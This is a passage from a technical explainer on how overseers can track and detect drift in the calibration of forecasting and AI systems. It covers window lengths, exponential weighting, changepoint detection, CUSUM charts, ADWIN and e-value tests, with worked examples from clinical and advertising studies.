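| 200 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 317 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| 2,000 | 10.0 | 0.9 | 10.0 |

Using anywhere from 200 to 500 outcomes works nearly as well as using 317, so a rough estimate of the drift is enough. Badly underestimating the drift leads to a larger error than badly overestimating it. An overseer who thinks the drift is ten times faster than it is will use 68 outcomes and have an error of 4.8 points, while one who thinks it is ten times slower will use about 1,470 and have an error of 7.4 points.

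*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) derives the same relationship for any bounded measure whose average moves by at most a fixed amount $d$ per period. The best window is proportional to $d^{-2/3}$, and the remaining error is proportional to $d^{1/3}$, which is known to be the best possible rate. Drift that is ten times slower therefore only about halves the error. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) reaches a matching result for conformal prediction. With drift of this kind, the best window grows as the two-thirds power of the record's length, so a record eight times as long justifies a window only four times as long.

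The right window depends heavily on the number of cases per year. EuroSCORE, for example, overpredicted by 1.5 percentage points in 2001 and by 4.8 in 2011, a period that covered about 317,000 operations. If the error grew steadily, the formula gives a window of about 18,000 operations, or seven months of national data. A hospital with 1,000 operations a year and the same yearly drift would need about 1,800 operations, or almost two years of data, and its estimate would still have about three times the error of the national one.

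The best window is longer when outcomes are correlated, and the variance factor of 3.7 from the earlier example of 20 groups would raise it from 317 forecasts to about 490. It is shorter when outcomes take a long time to arrive. If the newest scored forecast is 650 forecasts old, the gap has moved by 6.5 points since the system made that forecast, and the best window falls to about 150. However, no average of past outcomes can correct for those 6.5 points.

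An overseer could try to remove the lag by fitting a straight line to the record and reading off its endpoint. For the same window, this quadruples the variance due to chance. Over 317 outcomes, the standard error of the fitted slope is about 2.5 times as large as the drift, so the slope would often have the wrong sign. A longer window makes the slope more precise, but only if the drift has kept the same rate throughout.

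### Exponential weighting for a gap that wanders

Steady drift can't continue for long, and in many settings the gap is as likely to shrink as to grow. Suppose that it takes a small random step between outcomes, with mean zero and variance $q$. The best way to update the estimated gap $\hat g$ after each outcome is then to move it a fixed fraction $K$ of the way towards the new observation:

$$\hat g_{\text{new}} = \hat g_{\text{old}} + K\left[(o-p) - \hat g_{\text{old}}\right].$$

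To find $K$, let $P$ be the variance of the error in the estimate just before an outcome arrives. The fraction that minimises the new error is $K = P/(P+s^2)$. The outcome reduces the variance to $(1-K)P$, and the next random step adds $q$. In the long run these two effects balance, so $KP = q$. Substituting $P = Ks^2/(1-K)$ gives

$$\frac{K^2}{1-K} = \frac{q}{s^2}.$$

The *Kalman filter* is a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements. In its steady state, it gives the newest outcome weight $K$, the one before it $K(1-K)$, the one before that $K(1-K)^2$, and so on.

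The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted outcomes that would leave the same chance error. For weights $w_i$ it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{2-K}{K}.$$

The half-life, the number of outcomes it takes for a weight to halve, is $\ln 0.5/\ln(1-K)$. With $s^2 = 0.16$ and $q = 0.000001$, $K$ is about 0.0025, the effective sample size is about 800, and the half-life is about 277 outcomes.

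| $q$ | Typical movement over 1,000 outcomes | $K$ | Effective sample size | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 1 point | 0.0008 | 2,530 | 877 |
| 0.000001 | 3 points | 0.0025 | 800 | 277 |
| 0.00001 | 10 points | 0.0079 | 253 | 88 |

The best memory is longer here than under steady drift because random steps partly cancel. With $q = 0.000001$, the gap typically moves one point over 100 outcomes, the same as in the steady example, but over 400 outcomes it typically moves two points instead of four.

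Choosing between a flat window and exponential weights matters much less than choosing their length. For this wandering gap, the exponential scheme has an error of 2.0 points and the best flat window, about 690 outcomes, has an error of 2.1. Under steady drift, the best version of each has the same error. Exponential weights have a practical advantage because they let old misses fade gradually, whereas the average over a flat window can jump when an old miss drops out, and an overseer could mistake that jump for new evidence.

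The overseer has to estimate $q$ from the record by checking whether the gap varies more from month to month than chance alone would produce. Suppose a system makes 200 forecasts at 80% each month, and the month-to-month change in observed frequency has a standard deviation of 5 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4 points. The excess variance, 0.0025 − 0.0016 = 0.0009, is about 133 times $q$ for months of this size, so $q$ is about 0.000007 and the half-life is about 107 outcomes. But with only a year of monthly changes, the measured variance is uncertain by at least 40%, so the true $q$ could be close to zero or twice this estimate.

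Researchers who update clinical models use the same idea and call it a *forgetting factor*. They treat the old estimate as a Bayesian prior and make it less certain before each update by dividing its variance by a number $\lambda$ slightly below 1. For a simple record of events and non-events, this amounts to multiplying both old counts by $\lambda$ before adding the new outcome. With $\lambda = 1 - K = 0.9975$, the total of the discounted counts settles at 400. This is lower than the effective sample size of 800 because it also allows for how far the gap may have moved since the outcomes occurred.

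Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, reviewed eleven papers on models that update over time. One paper used a forgetting factor of 0.99, but the effect of that factor depends on how often it is applied. Old evidence loses half its weight after 69 outcomes if the factor is applied at every outcome, or after almost six years if it is applied once a month. Jenkins and colleagues list the choice of the factor as an unsolved problem and point out that all the methods assume gradual change.

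### Sudden changes

A system with a long record of good calibration might have only 34 of its last 50 forecasts at 80% come true. A calibrated system would do that badly or worse about 3% of the time. The probability that the system has changed also depends on how common such changes are and how likely this result would be if it had changed, so the 3% figure does not imply a 97% chance of a change.

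Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying the prior odds of a change by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the data are if the system changed than if it did not. The alternative that fits best is a true frequency of 68%, exactly what the overseer observed. Its likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.68}{0.80}\right)^{34}\left(\frac{0.32}{0.20}\right)^{16} \approx 7.3 .$$

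No other frequency gives a higher ratio, but this ratio overstates the evidence because the hypothesis comes from the data. If we instead assume that a change was equally likely to leave the true frequency anywhere between 0% and 100%, the ratio is only about 1.2, because most of those frequencies would have made 34 out of 50 very unlikely.

| Frequency if the system changed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of change (5% prior) | Probability of change (50% prior) |
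|---|---|---|---|
| 68%, fitted to the data | 7.3 | 28% | 88% |
| Anywhere from 50% to 80% | 3.9 | 17% | 80% |
| Anywhere from 0% to 100% | 1.2 | 6% | 55% |

With a 5% prior, the system probably hasn't changed, even under the assumption most favourable to a change. If the overseer averages over the possibilities that it has and hasn't changed, the next forecasts at 80% should come true about 77% to 79% of the time, not 68%. The 50% prior would suit an overseer who knows that the provider replaced the model just before those 50 forecasts. With that prior, the same outcomes make a change more likely than not under all three assumptions, though barely under the last.

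More data narrows the disagreement slowly. If 68 of 100 forecasts come true, a 5% prior that calibration has changed rises to 74%, 52% or 25%, depending on which alternative the overseer assumes. An overseer should therefore write down beforehand what a plausible change would look like. The middle row, where forecasts become overconfident by up to 30 points, describes a failing system more reasonably than either extreme.

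This calculation assumes that any change happened exactly 50 outcomes ago. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) drops that assumption and tracks the *run length*, the number of outcomes since the last change. The algorithm keeps a probability for each possible run length, along with an estimate based only on the outcomes in that run. When a new outcome arrives, each run either grows by one or ends, and run lengths whose estimates predicted the outcome well gain probability. The final estimate is an average across run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. It therefore draws on a long history during stable periods and can shift to mostly recent outcomes within a few dozen outcomes of a large change.

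The *hazard* is the chance that a run ends at any given step. The simplest version sets it to a constant $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now the average number of outcomes between changes. If changes come once in 1,000 outcomes, the chance of at least one in the last 50 is 4.9%, which is close to the 5% prior above. A constant hazard means a change is equally likely however long ago the last one was. That suits unforeseen events better than software releases, for which the overseer could raise the hazard around expected release dates.

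The standard model also assumes that calibration is constant between changes, and that outcomes from before the last change don't help predict the next outcome. *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (2019) states the second assumption explicitly, and also assumes that each period's parameters are drawn independently. For an AI system, this often understates how useful the earlier outcomes are, because a new version usually resembles the old one. The model also handles slow drift poorly, because it can represent it only as a series of small jumps.

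### Windows that set their own length

Adaptive windows need no assumption about the type of change. Han and colleagues consider every window that ends with the latest period. A long window has little noise but may contain outdated outcomes, so their method compares each window's average with the averages of all the shorter windows inside it. If they differ by more than noise can explain, the method adds the excess to the longer window's estimated error. It then picks the window with the lowest total error.

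Suppose a system makes 200 forecasts a month, each at 80% probability. For the first six months 80% of them come true, and for the next two months 70% do. In the table, differences of up to two standard errors count as noise, which is a simplification of the paper's formula.

| Window | Came true | Noise allowance (points) | Excess difference (points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 70% | 5.7 | 0 | 5.7 |
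| 2 months | 70% | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 5 months | 76% | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 months | 77.5% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The method chooses a five-month window and estimates 76%, although the true frequency is now 70%. The five-month and two-month estimates differ by six points, just within the combined allowance of 6.5. If the frequency had dropped to 60%, the method would have chosen a three-month window and estimated 67%. Adaptive windows thus tend to average over small changes, though they react to large ones.

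Han and colleagues guarantee that their method's error will be within a modest factor of that of the best window in hindsight. In practice, the method does about as well as a good fixed window without anyone having to know which one that is. They tested it on choosing between models, not on estimating calibration. For the share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints, which drifted slowly over 200 weeks, the best fixed window was 64 weeks. The adaptive method had about 40% more error than that window (0.0024 against 0.0017), and using only the latest week did far worse than either (0.0067). For apartment prices in Dubai, which moved abruptly, the best fixed window was four months, and the adaptive method came close to matching it.

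Other methods have similar aims. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses wavelets, which split a signal into slow and fast components, and needs no explicit window. ADWIN, which compares the older and newer parts of a sliding window, is better known for detecting drift. Some clinical teams fix the number of patients instead. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used the latest 2,000 for its models of Covid-19 patients, a number based on formulas for the sample size that a regression needs. The exact window length may also matter less if the overseer refits often, since *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration was the least sensitive to it.

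None of these methods detects regular patterns such as seasons, which Han and colleagues leave to future work. They also treat outcomes as independent, which is wrong for a million outcomes from the same few hours.

### Fresh data in click prediction

Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, tested how much recent data a correction needs in advertising, where outcomes arrive so fast that data should not be scarce (CTR stands for click-through rate). The test used a public log of 40.4 million ad impressions from ten days in October 2014, and 17% of the impressions led to a click. Bidding software multiplies the predicted click probability by the value of a click, so the probability itself has to be accurate.

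Liu trained a logistic regression and two neural networks, DeepFM and DCN-v2, on five consecutive days and tested them on the next four. Liu then moved the training period forward by a day and repeated the test. Liu also trained every model on a random split of the log, in which training and test impressions come from the same days, as is usual in published tests. Liu trained each model with three random seeds in every setup.

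The random split made calibration look better than it was on future days. The logistic regression had an ECE of 0.0092 on the first test day after the earlier training period, but 0.0051 under the random split. Across all models and days, the random split gave the lower ECE in 20 to 23 of 24 comparisons, depending on the seed. For the neural networks, however, the size of the difference varied so much between seeds that Liu draws no conclusion from it.

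Calibration error did not grow steadily with time since training. For the logistic regression, the average ECE on the four test days was 0.0091, 0.0116, 0.0082 and 0.0057 after the earlier training period, and 0.0095, 0.0099, 0.0073 and 0.0107 after the later one. The error also changed direction. After the earlier training period, all three models predicted too few clicks on Sunday and Monday and too many on Wednesday. The formula for steady drift would not work here because it cannot represent a gap that changes sign within days.

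Liu next corrected each day's predictions with a curve fitted to the six hours before it. For the first test day, Liu used that day's first six hours instead. Fitting to the latest period alone is common practice, and *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) includes it among its standard baselines for loan models. Liu tried both Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the model's scores, and isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that keeps the predictions in order.

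The correction reduced ECE by 61% at best, but it increased ECE in 14 to 17 of 48 applications and, in the worst case, more than doubled it, from 0.0054 to 0.0112. Too little data is very unlikely to be the main reason, since the six-hour samples contained between 620,000 and a million impressions. In that worst case, the model's predictions were 0.7 percentage points too low in the fitting hours but 0.3 points too high the next day, so the correction raised predictions that were already too high.

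Liu varied the number of hours of data used for fitting to find a better amount. The counts below leave out the first test day because a longer fitting period would have used up part of it, so each seed has 36 applications.

| Data used for the correction | Median impressions | Applications made worse, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Last hour | 90,000 | 15–18 |
| Last 3 hours | 280,000 | 16–20 |
| Last 6 hours | 740,000 | 13–17 |
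| Last 12 hours | 1,860,000 | 3–5 |
| Last 24 hours | 3,830,000 | 9–11 |
| Sparse sample of last 12 hours | 93,000 | 4–7 |

The most informative result comes from the sparse sample. Liu randomly sampled the 12 hours of impressions down to the size of the last hour's data, about 5% of the total. This sample achieved 88% of the improvement that the full 12 hours brought over the last hour alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from covering more hours rather than from having more impressions.

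This pattern appears in a simple model where each hour's calibration gap varies independently around the day's average with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An hour of 93,000 impressions measures that hour's gap to within 0.12 points, but the day's average only to within 0.51. The full 12 hours measure the day's average to within 0.15 points, and the sparse sample measures it to within 0.19. The effective sample size is closer to the number of hours than to the number of clicks. Liu suggests a similar interpretation but did not test it separately from other effects of a longer span.

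The 24-hour result is harder to explain. The additional older data could have made the correction stale, but six-hour periods did not get steadily worse with age. Data from the afternoon before the test day worked better than data from that evening, which was more recent. The extra hours in the 24-hour sample ran from midnight to noon, and using either half of that period alone did more harm than good. But each hour of the day had a fixed age in this design, and the afternoon had the most impressions, so we can't tell from this study whether age, time of day or sample size mattered.

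Liu also tried applying the isotonic correction only when ECE in the fitting hours was high, but a threshold chosen on the earlier training period brought no detectable benefit on the later one. In a simulated auction, the six-hour corrections changed profits by −0.21% to +0.26%, so errors this small may not matter to every user.

All of this comes from one ten-day log from 2014, and the two test periods share three of their four calendar days, so they provide little independent confirmation. The twelve-hour figure therefore shouldn't be treated as a rule for other systems. The lesson about which kind of data to use is stronger, because outcomes within the same hour or day often share causes in other fields too. An overseer choosing between 1,000 outcomes from yesterday and 1,000 from across the past month should usually prefer the month, unless something is known to have changed.

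### When early errors keep their weight

If neither the system nor its surroundings have changed, old outcomes are as informative as new ones and the best window is the whole record, though it is hard to know that nothing has changed. EuroSCORE II's overestimation stayed about the same for seven years, so an overseer who used only its latest quarter would have discarded most of the evidence and gained nothing.

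Overseers also need a long record to judge forecasts that rarely fail. Suppose 20 of a system's 200 monthly forecasts are at 99%. A window of 317 outcomes contains about 32 of them. If the system is calibrated, there is a 72% chance that none of the 32 fails. If 3% of such forecasts fail, the chance is still 38%. Two years of data contain 480 forecasts at 99%, and the overseer would expect about five failures if the system is calibrated and 14 if the failure rate is 3%. It can therefore make sense to use a short window for forecasts at 80% and the entire record for forecasts at 99%.

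The same problem arises in clinical models with rare risk factors. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of several ways to update a model every three months, including cases with few events and a risk factor that only 1% of people had. Bayesian updating, which carries the old estimates forward as a discounted prior, performed well overall, even with few events. How well refitting the model from scratch worked depended on the sample size, and refitting made the estimated effects jump from one period to the next. But on real data on Covid-19 deaths, a rare outcome, no method was best throughout.

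Past conditions can also return. Suppose a system that forecasts deliveries was badly overconfident last December, when warehouses were busy. With 200 forecasts a month and a half-life of 277 outcomes, those errors keep only 0.4% of their original weight by the following November, just before the next busy December. The overseer can prevent this by labelling each forecast with its conditions and keeping a separate record for each set of conditions, so that December errors lose weight only as outcomes from later Decembers are recorded.

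Early errors no longer deserve weight once their cause is gone. The clearest cases are a new model version, a rewritten prompt or a known change in the world, such as a new treatment. Jenkins and colleagues mention the introduction of less invasive heart surgery, which contributed to EuroSCORE's overprediction. The overseer should start a new record on the date of such a change, without waiting for statistical evidence, and decide separately how much of the old record to carry over.

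If a broken data feed caused several misses and has since been repaired, the overseer should exclude either every forecast that relied on the feed while it was broken or none of them. The forecasts that came true during that period used the same feed, so deleting only the misses would make the system look more accurate than it was.

### Carrying part of a record across versions

A new version rarely has nothing in common with the old one, so discarding the entire record wastes information. How much to keep depends on how much calibration usually changes between versions. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of that change. An old record of $n_{\text{old}}$ outcomes then tells the overseer as much about the new version as

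$$n_{\text{carry}} = \frac{s^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n_{\text{old}}}$$

outcomes from the new version itself. If calibration typically changes by 5 points, even an infinitely long record is worth only 0.16/0.0025 = 64 outcomes.

This gives an estimate for the earlier example, in which 800 of a model's 1,000 forecasts at 80% came true, followed by 13 of the new version's first 20. The success rate was 79.7% over the full record and 65% for the new version alone. With $\tau$ at 5 points, the old record counts as 60 outcomes, 48 of them successes. Adding the new version's 13 out of 20 gives 61 out of 80, or 76%.

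| Typical change between versions | Old record counts as | Estimate for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 286 outcomes | 79% |
| 5 points | 60 outcomes | 76% |
| 10 points | 16 outcomes | 72% |

The old record's share of the weight shrinks as new outcomes arrive. With $\tau$ at 5 points, it would be less than a quarter after 200 outcomes from the new version. The value of $\tau$ is hard to estimate because most overseers have seen only a few version changes. They can estimate it from the changes they have measured, after subtracting the part due to chance, or report results for several values of $\tau$, as in the table.

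Comparing the versions directly can replace much of this guesswork. Balachandran (2026) points out in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that if two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the outcome can't affect the comparison. An overseer checking whether an update has reduced accuracy therefore needs outcomes only for the questions on which the versions disagree. In the paper's tests with 785 pairs of old and new classifiers, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no outcomes because the models disagreed so rarely.

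Two stated probabilities are seldom identical, so this does not apply directly to calibration. Balachandran extends the theory to scores that change smoothly with the model's output, but the experiments cover only classification. Under this extension, if two versions' probabilities differ by an average of one percentage point on the same questions, their Brier scores can differ by at most 0.02. That limit is loose compared with the expected score of 0.16 for a calibrated 80% forecast.

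Comparing two versions' forecasts on the same questions gives the exact difference between their average gaps. Suppose both versions forecast the same 500 open questions, and the new version's probabilities are three points higher on average. The outcomes will be the same for both versions, so the new version's average gap on those questions will be three points lower than the old version's. If the old version was calibrated on such questions, then before any of them resolve, the overseer can expect the new one to overestimate by three points. The comparison doesn't show whether the new forecasts are too extreme, and the old version's gap has to be measured on similar questions.

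The type of update is a poor guide to how much of the record to keep. In Balachandran's tests, storing a classifier's weights at 8-bit or 4-bit precision barely changed its accuracy, but another compression method that an engineer might also assume to be safe reduced accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points. Running the old and new versions on the same questions for a few weeks would show differences of that size.

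### Reporting three windows together

Every window or weighting scheme depends on an assumption about how calibration changes, and a single figure hides it. An overseer can make the assumption visible by reporting a short window, a long window and one restricted to matching conditions. The delivery system might have this record for its 80% forecasts at the start of December:

| Window | Came true | 95% interval |
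|---|---|---|
| Last 100 outcomes | 72% | 63–80% |
| All 2,000 outcomes since the last version change | 79% | 77–81% |
| 120 outcomes from earlier Decembers | 70% | 61–77% |

The long window alone would suggest that the system is almost perfectly calibrated. The short window alone might suggest that it has recently got worse, although its interval reaches 80%. Another explanation, based on the December record, is that the system has always been overconfident when warehouses are busy. In that case the overseer should expect about 70% for the coming weeks and a return to normal afterwards. If the figure for earlier Decembers had been 80%, the short window's result would reflect either chance or a real change, and the overseer would have more reason to look for a cause.

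When the short and long windows agree and conditions are ordinary, the long window gives the better estimate because it is more precise. If the long window spans a version change, the outcomes from before the change should count only as the reduced number calculated above. The December outcomes in this example would need the same discount if they came from an older version.

The overseer should define all three windows before looking at the results, since people easily overreact or underreact to a run of recent errors. The overseer should also report how many outcomes each figure is based on and how many separate days or events those outcomes came from.

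## Detecting a change while monitoring continuously

A test that works on one batch of forecasts will produce many false alarms if an overseer repeats it every day. Suppose an overseer tests a perfectly calibrated system at the 5% level each day, using a fresh batch of outcomes. The test will give a false alarm on one day in 20 on average, or about 18 times a year. The chance of a year without any is less than one in 100 million.

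Testing the whole accumulated record each time is less bad because successive tests share most of their data, but the chance of at least one false alarm still rises from 5% after one look to about 14% after five equally spaced looks, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that a p-value requires a sample size fixed in advance, so peeking at the data along the way invalidates the test.

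A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of daily tests to about 5%, the overseer can divide 5% by 365 and act only on p-values below 0.00014. That requires a gap of 3.8 standard errors instead of 1.96, so each batch needs nearly three times as many outcomes to reveal the same change. If testing continues past the year, the chance of a false alarm keeps rising.

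A monitor's *false alarm rate* is how often it signals a change when there has been none, and its *detection delay* is the number of outcomes between a real change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. A good monitor has a short delay for a given false alarm rate.

### The calibration CUSUM

Daily tests are slow partly because each one starts from nothing. A drop too small to show up on Monday leaves no trace in Tuesday's test. The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced for quality control in 1954, carries the evidence forward. Franck and colleagues adapted it to calibration, using the same two-parameter formula as their batch test:

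1. Choose a form of miscalibration worth catching, such as a halving of the odds. An 80% forecast has odds of 4 to 1, so the alternative is 2 to 1, or 66.7%.
2. Score each outcome by the logarithm of its probability under the alternative divided by its probability under the stated forecast. If an 80% forecast comes true, the score is ln(0.667/0.8) = −0.18. If it fails, the score is ln(0.333/0.2) = +0.51.
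3. Add the score $W_t$ to a running sum that never falls below zero: $S_t = \max(0, S_{t-1} + W_t)$.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum exceeds a control limit.

Nine forecasts at 80% might go like this:

| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came true | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Score | −0.18 | +0.51 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.18 | +0.51 | +0.51 | −0.18 | +0.51 |
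| Sum | 0 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 1.35 |

Without the floor at zero, the sum would fall far below zero during a long calibrated period, and new errors would have to bring it back up before it could trigger an alarm. The floor also helps to date a change. If the sum above later triggered an alarm, the overseer would look for a cause around the sixth forecast, just after the sum was last at zero.

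The same sum can include forecasts at other probabilities. A 20% forecast, for instance, scores −0.59 if the event happens and +0.11 if it doesn't. Without the floor, January's 200 outcomes in the opening example would lower the sum by 7.7, and June's would raise it by 6.2.

The alternative hypothesis determines how much a confident miss counts. A chart for halved odds adds only 0.68 for a failure at 99%, hardly more than for a failure at 80%, because halving the odds lowers 99% only to 98%. A chart for a calibration slope of ½ adds 2.2 for the same failure, because that slope lowers 99% to about 91%. An overseer who worries about overconfidence should therefore run a chart for the slope.

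For a system whose forecasts are all at 80%, a fixed limit on the halved-odds chart gives roughly these results:

| Limit | Outcomes between false alarms | Outcomes to detect a fall to 66.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 48 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 68 |
| 5 | 4,300 | 88 |
| 6 | 12,000 | 108 |

Each step up in the limit makes false alarms almost three times rarer and adds only about 20 outcomes to the delay. Overseers can therefore make false alarms very rare with an acceptable delay if the real change is about as large as the alternative. If the frequency drops only to 75%, the sum still tends to fall, because it rises on average only when fewer than 73.7% of the forecasts come true. With a limit of 4, detection then takes roughly 270 outcomes instead of 68.

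### Control limits and run lengths

A fixed limit would give a varying false alarm rate when a system's forecasts vary. Franck and colleagues therefore compute a new limit at every time point by simulation. They draw 5,000 random sets of outcomes from the probabilities stated in the current forecasts, so the simulated system is calibrated. They score these outcomes and add the scores to simulated sums from the previous step, leaving out sums that had already crossed the limit. The new limit is the value that only a fraction $\alpha$ of the simulated sums exceed. The chance of a false alarm at any step, given none so far, is then about $\alpha$.

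They tested the chart with $\alpha$ = 0.005, which should produce a false alarm every 200 time points on average. The forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one outcome per time point, the number of outcomes before an alarm (the *run length*) was as follows:

| True state | Average | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, chart for doubled odds | 234 | 169 | 507 |
| Calibrated, chart for a slope of 2 | 225 | 163 | 497 |
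| Odds twice as high as stated | 37 | 29 | 76 |
| Odds half as high as stated | 38 | 30 | 76 |
| Slope of 2 (forecasts too timid) | 43 | 35 | 72 |
| Slope of ½ (forecasts too extreme) | 28 | 21 | 57 |

Across all settings, including those with several outcomes per time point, the average for a calibrated system ranged from 205 to 234. These averages are slightly above 200 because the sums can take only certain values.

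An overseer shouldn't copy this $\alpha$, which Franck and colleagues chose to keep the simulations short. With 200 outcomes a month, it would produce nearly one false alarm a month. The delays are also shorter than an overseer should expect, because each chart's alternative matched the true miscalibration exactly.

A more realistic test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of vehicles and animals. Franck and colleagues trained a neural network to tell the two apart but withheld all pictures of birds and planes. They then corrected its confidence scores and monitored it on 7,500 pictures, with $\alpha$ at 0.00001. The first 3,500 contained no birds or planes, and the chart did not signal. From picture 3,501 onwards, half of the pictures were of birds or planes. The chart signalled at picture 3,533, after 33 pictures from the new mix, about 16 of them of birds or planes. A control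 chart for a network trained on every kind of picture never signalled.

That alarm came from a chart for forecasts that are too extreme. A chart for events more frequent than forecast also caught the change, but charts for the two opposite errors missed it. An overseer who doesn't know how calibration will fail can run all four, but should give each a quarter of the intended $\alpha$ to keep the combined false alarm rate from growing. The test favoured the method in two ways. New kinds of case usually arrive a few at a time, which would delay the alarm. Franck and colleagues also fitted the correction to data from the monitoring phase, which real overseers don't have yet, so that the chart would start from a calibrated state. If the system is already miscalibrated, the sum starts climbing at once, as it did for the network's uncorrected scores.

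### Adaptive windows in hospitals

A CUSUM depends on a good guess about what will go wrong. ADWIN, the adaptive-window method that Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, instead looks for any change in an average. It keeps a window of recent values and tries every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a set amount, it signals a change and drops the older part. In its simplest form, for values that span a range of 1, the required difference is

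$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\varepsilon}},$$

where $n$ is the total number of values in the window and $\varepsilon$ limits the chance of a false alarm in that window. The logarithm pays for the many splits. With 1,000 older outcomes, 200 newer ones and $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, the difference must exceed 19 percentage points, so ADWIN would overlook quite serious drift if it worked directly on outcomes minus forecasts.

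ADWIN also detects changes only in what its input measures. If the overseer feeds it a record of right and wrong answers, it can't detect a loss of calibration that leaves accuracy unchanged, as in the January and June example.

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, address both problems by giving ADWIN a smoother input that measures calibration itself. Their system first maintains a "dynamic calibration curve", a running estimate of the true risk behind each stated risk. After every patient, online stochastic gradient descent (a method that adjusts a formula slightly after each observation) moves the curve towards the outcome. For a curve with intercept $a$ and slope $b$ that gives an estimate $\hat{c}$ for a forecast $p$, the simplest version of this step is

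$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\,(o-\hat{c}), \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta\,(o-\hat{c})\,\text{logit}(p),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the curve starts on the diagonal and $\eta$ is 0.05. If a forecast of 80% fails, the curve's value at 80% drops to 78.1%. If it comes true, the value rises to 80.5%. A larger $\eta$ makes the curve follow changes faster but adds noise, like a shorter memory in exponential weighting.

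A modified ADWIN takes the distance between each forecast and the curve as input and tests only for an increase in miscalibration. When it detects one, the system alerts the hospital and suggests using the data in the remaining window to update the model.

Davis and colleagues report that the system accurately detected calibration drift in simulations and case studies. In the simulations, the windows it proposed consisted mainly of data from after the drift began. This matters because an update fitted mostly to older patients would reproduce the old relation between forecasts and outcomes. However, successive distances are not independent because they come from one slowly moving curve, so ADWIN's usual limit on false alarms may not hold for them.

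A calibration curve requires only forecasts and outcomes, and Davis's dissertation, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, presents her methods as suitable for any model of a yes-or-no outcome. Franck and colleagues nonetheless describe the Davis system as usable only with logistic regression.

A fixed window is simpler to run than an adaptive one. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, researchers in New York City checked their Covid-19 models on the latest 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated a model if its miscalibration exceeded a threshold. The updated models stayed well calibrated through several waves of the pandemic and always outperformed the originals. But if the disease or its treatment changes just after one check, three quarters of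 the patients in the next window will be from before the change, and an adaptive window can discard them.

A detected change may also come from how the detector divides the data into windows and not from the process behind the data, as Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) observe in *The Window Dilemma*. If a delivery system is overconfident every December, comparing December with November shows a sharp decline in calibration, while comparing it with the previous December shows none. Both comparisons are correct, so the overseer should check which periods the detector compared before treating an alarm as evidence of a new problem.

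In a hospital, treatment can also delay an alarm, because its benefit can offset a rise in the patients' underlying risk.

### Bets that allow unlimited looks

A CUSUM that runs long enough will raise a false alarm about a stable system. *Anytime-valid* methods limit the chance of this ever happening, however often the overseer checks and whenever monitoring stops. They work like a series of bets that the system is miscalibrated.

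Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and stakes everything on each forecast at 80%. A forecast that comes true multiplies the stake by 0.833, and one that fails multiplies it by 1.667. Each multiplier is the outcome's probability if only two thirds of these forecasts come true, divided by its stated probability (0.667/0.8 and 0.333/0.2). If the system is calibrated, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.833 + 0.2 × 1.667 = 1, so the bet is fair. If only two thirds of the forecasts come true, the average is 1.11 and the gambler's expected wealth grows.

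Statisticians call such a multiplier an *e-value*: a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the system is calibrated. Multiplying successive e-values gives the gambler's wealth $M_t$. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) bases its calibration tests on Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, which for a calibrated system gives

$$P\left(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha .$$

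With $\alpha$ = 5%, the alarm threshold is £20. If a gambler had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, stopping there would give an expected wealth of more than £1, and no series of fair bets allows that.

The logarithm of the gambler's wealth is the CUSUM without the floor, and £20 corresponds to a limit of about 3. A limit of 3 gives a false alarm about every 500 outcomes with the floor, but without it the chance of ever having one is at most 5%. False alarms are more frequent with the floor because it repeatedly cancels the gambler's losses, which no fair game does.

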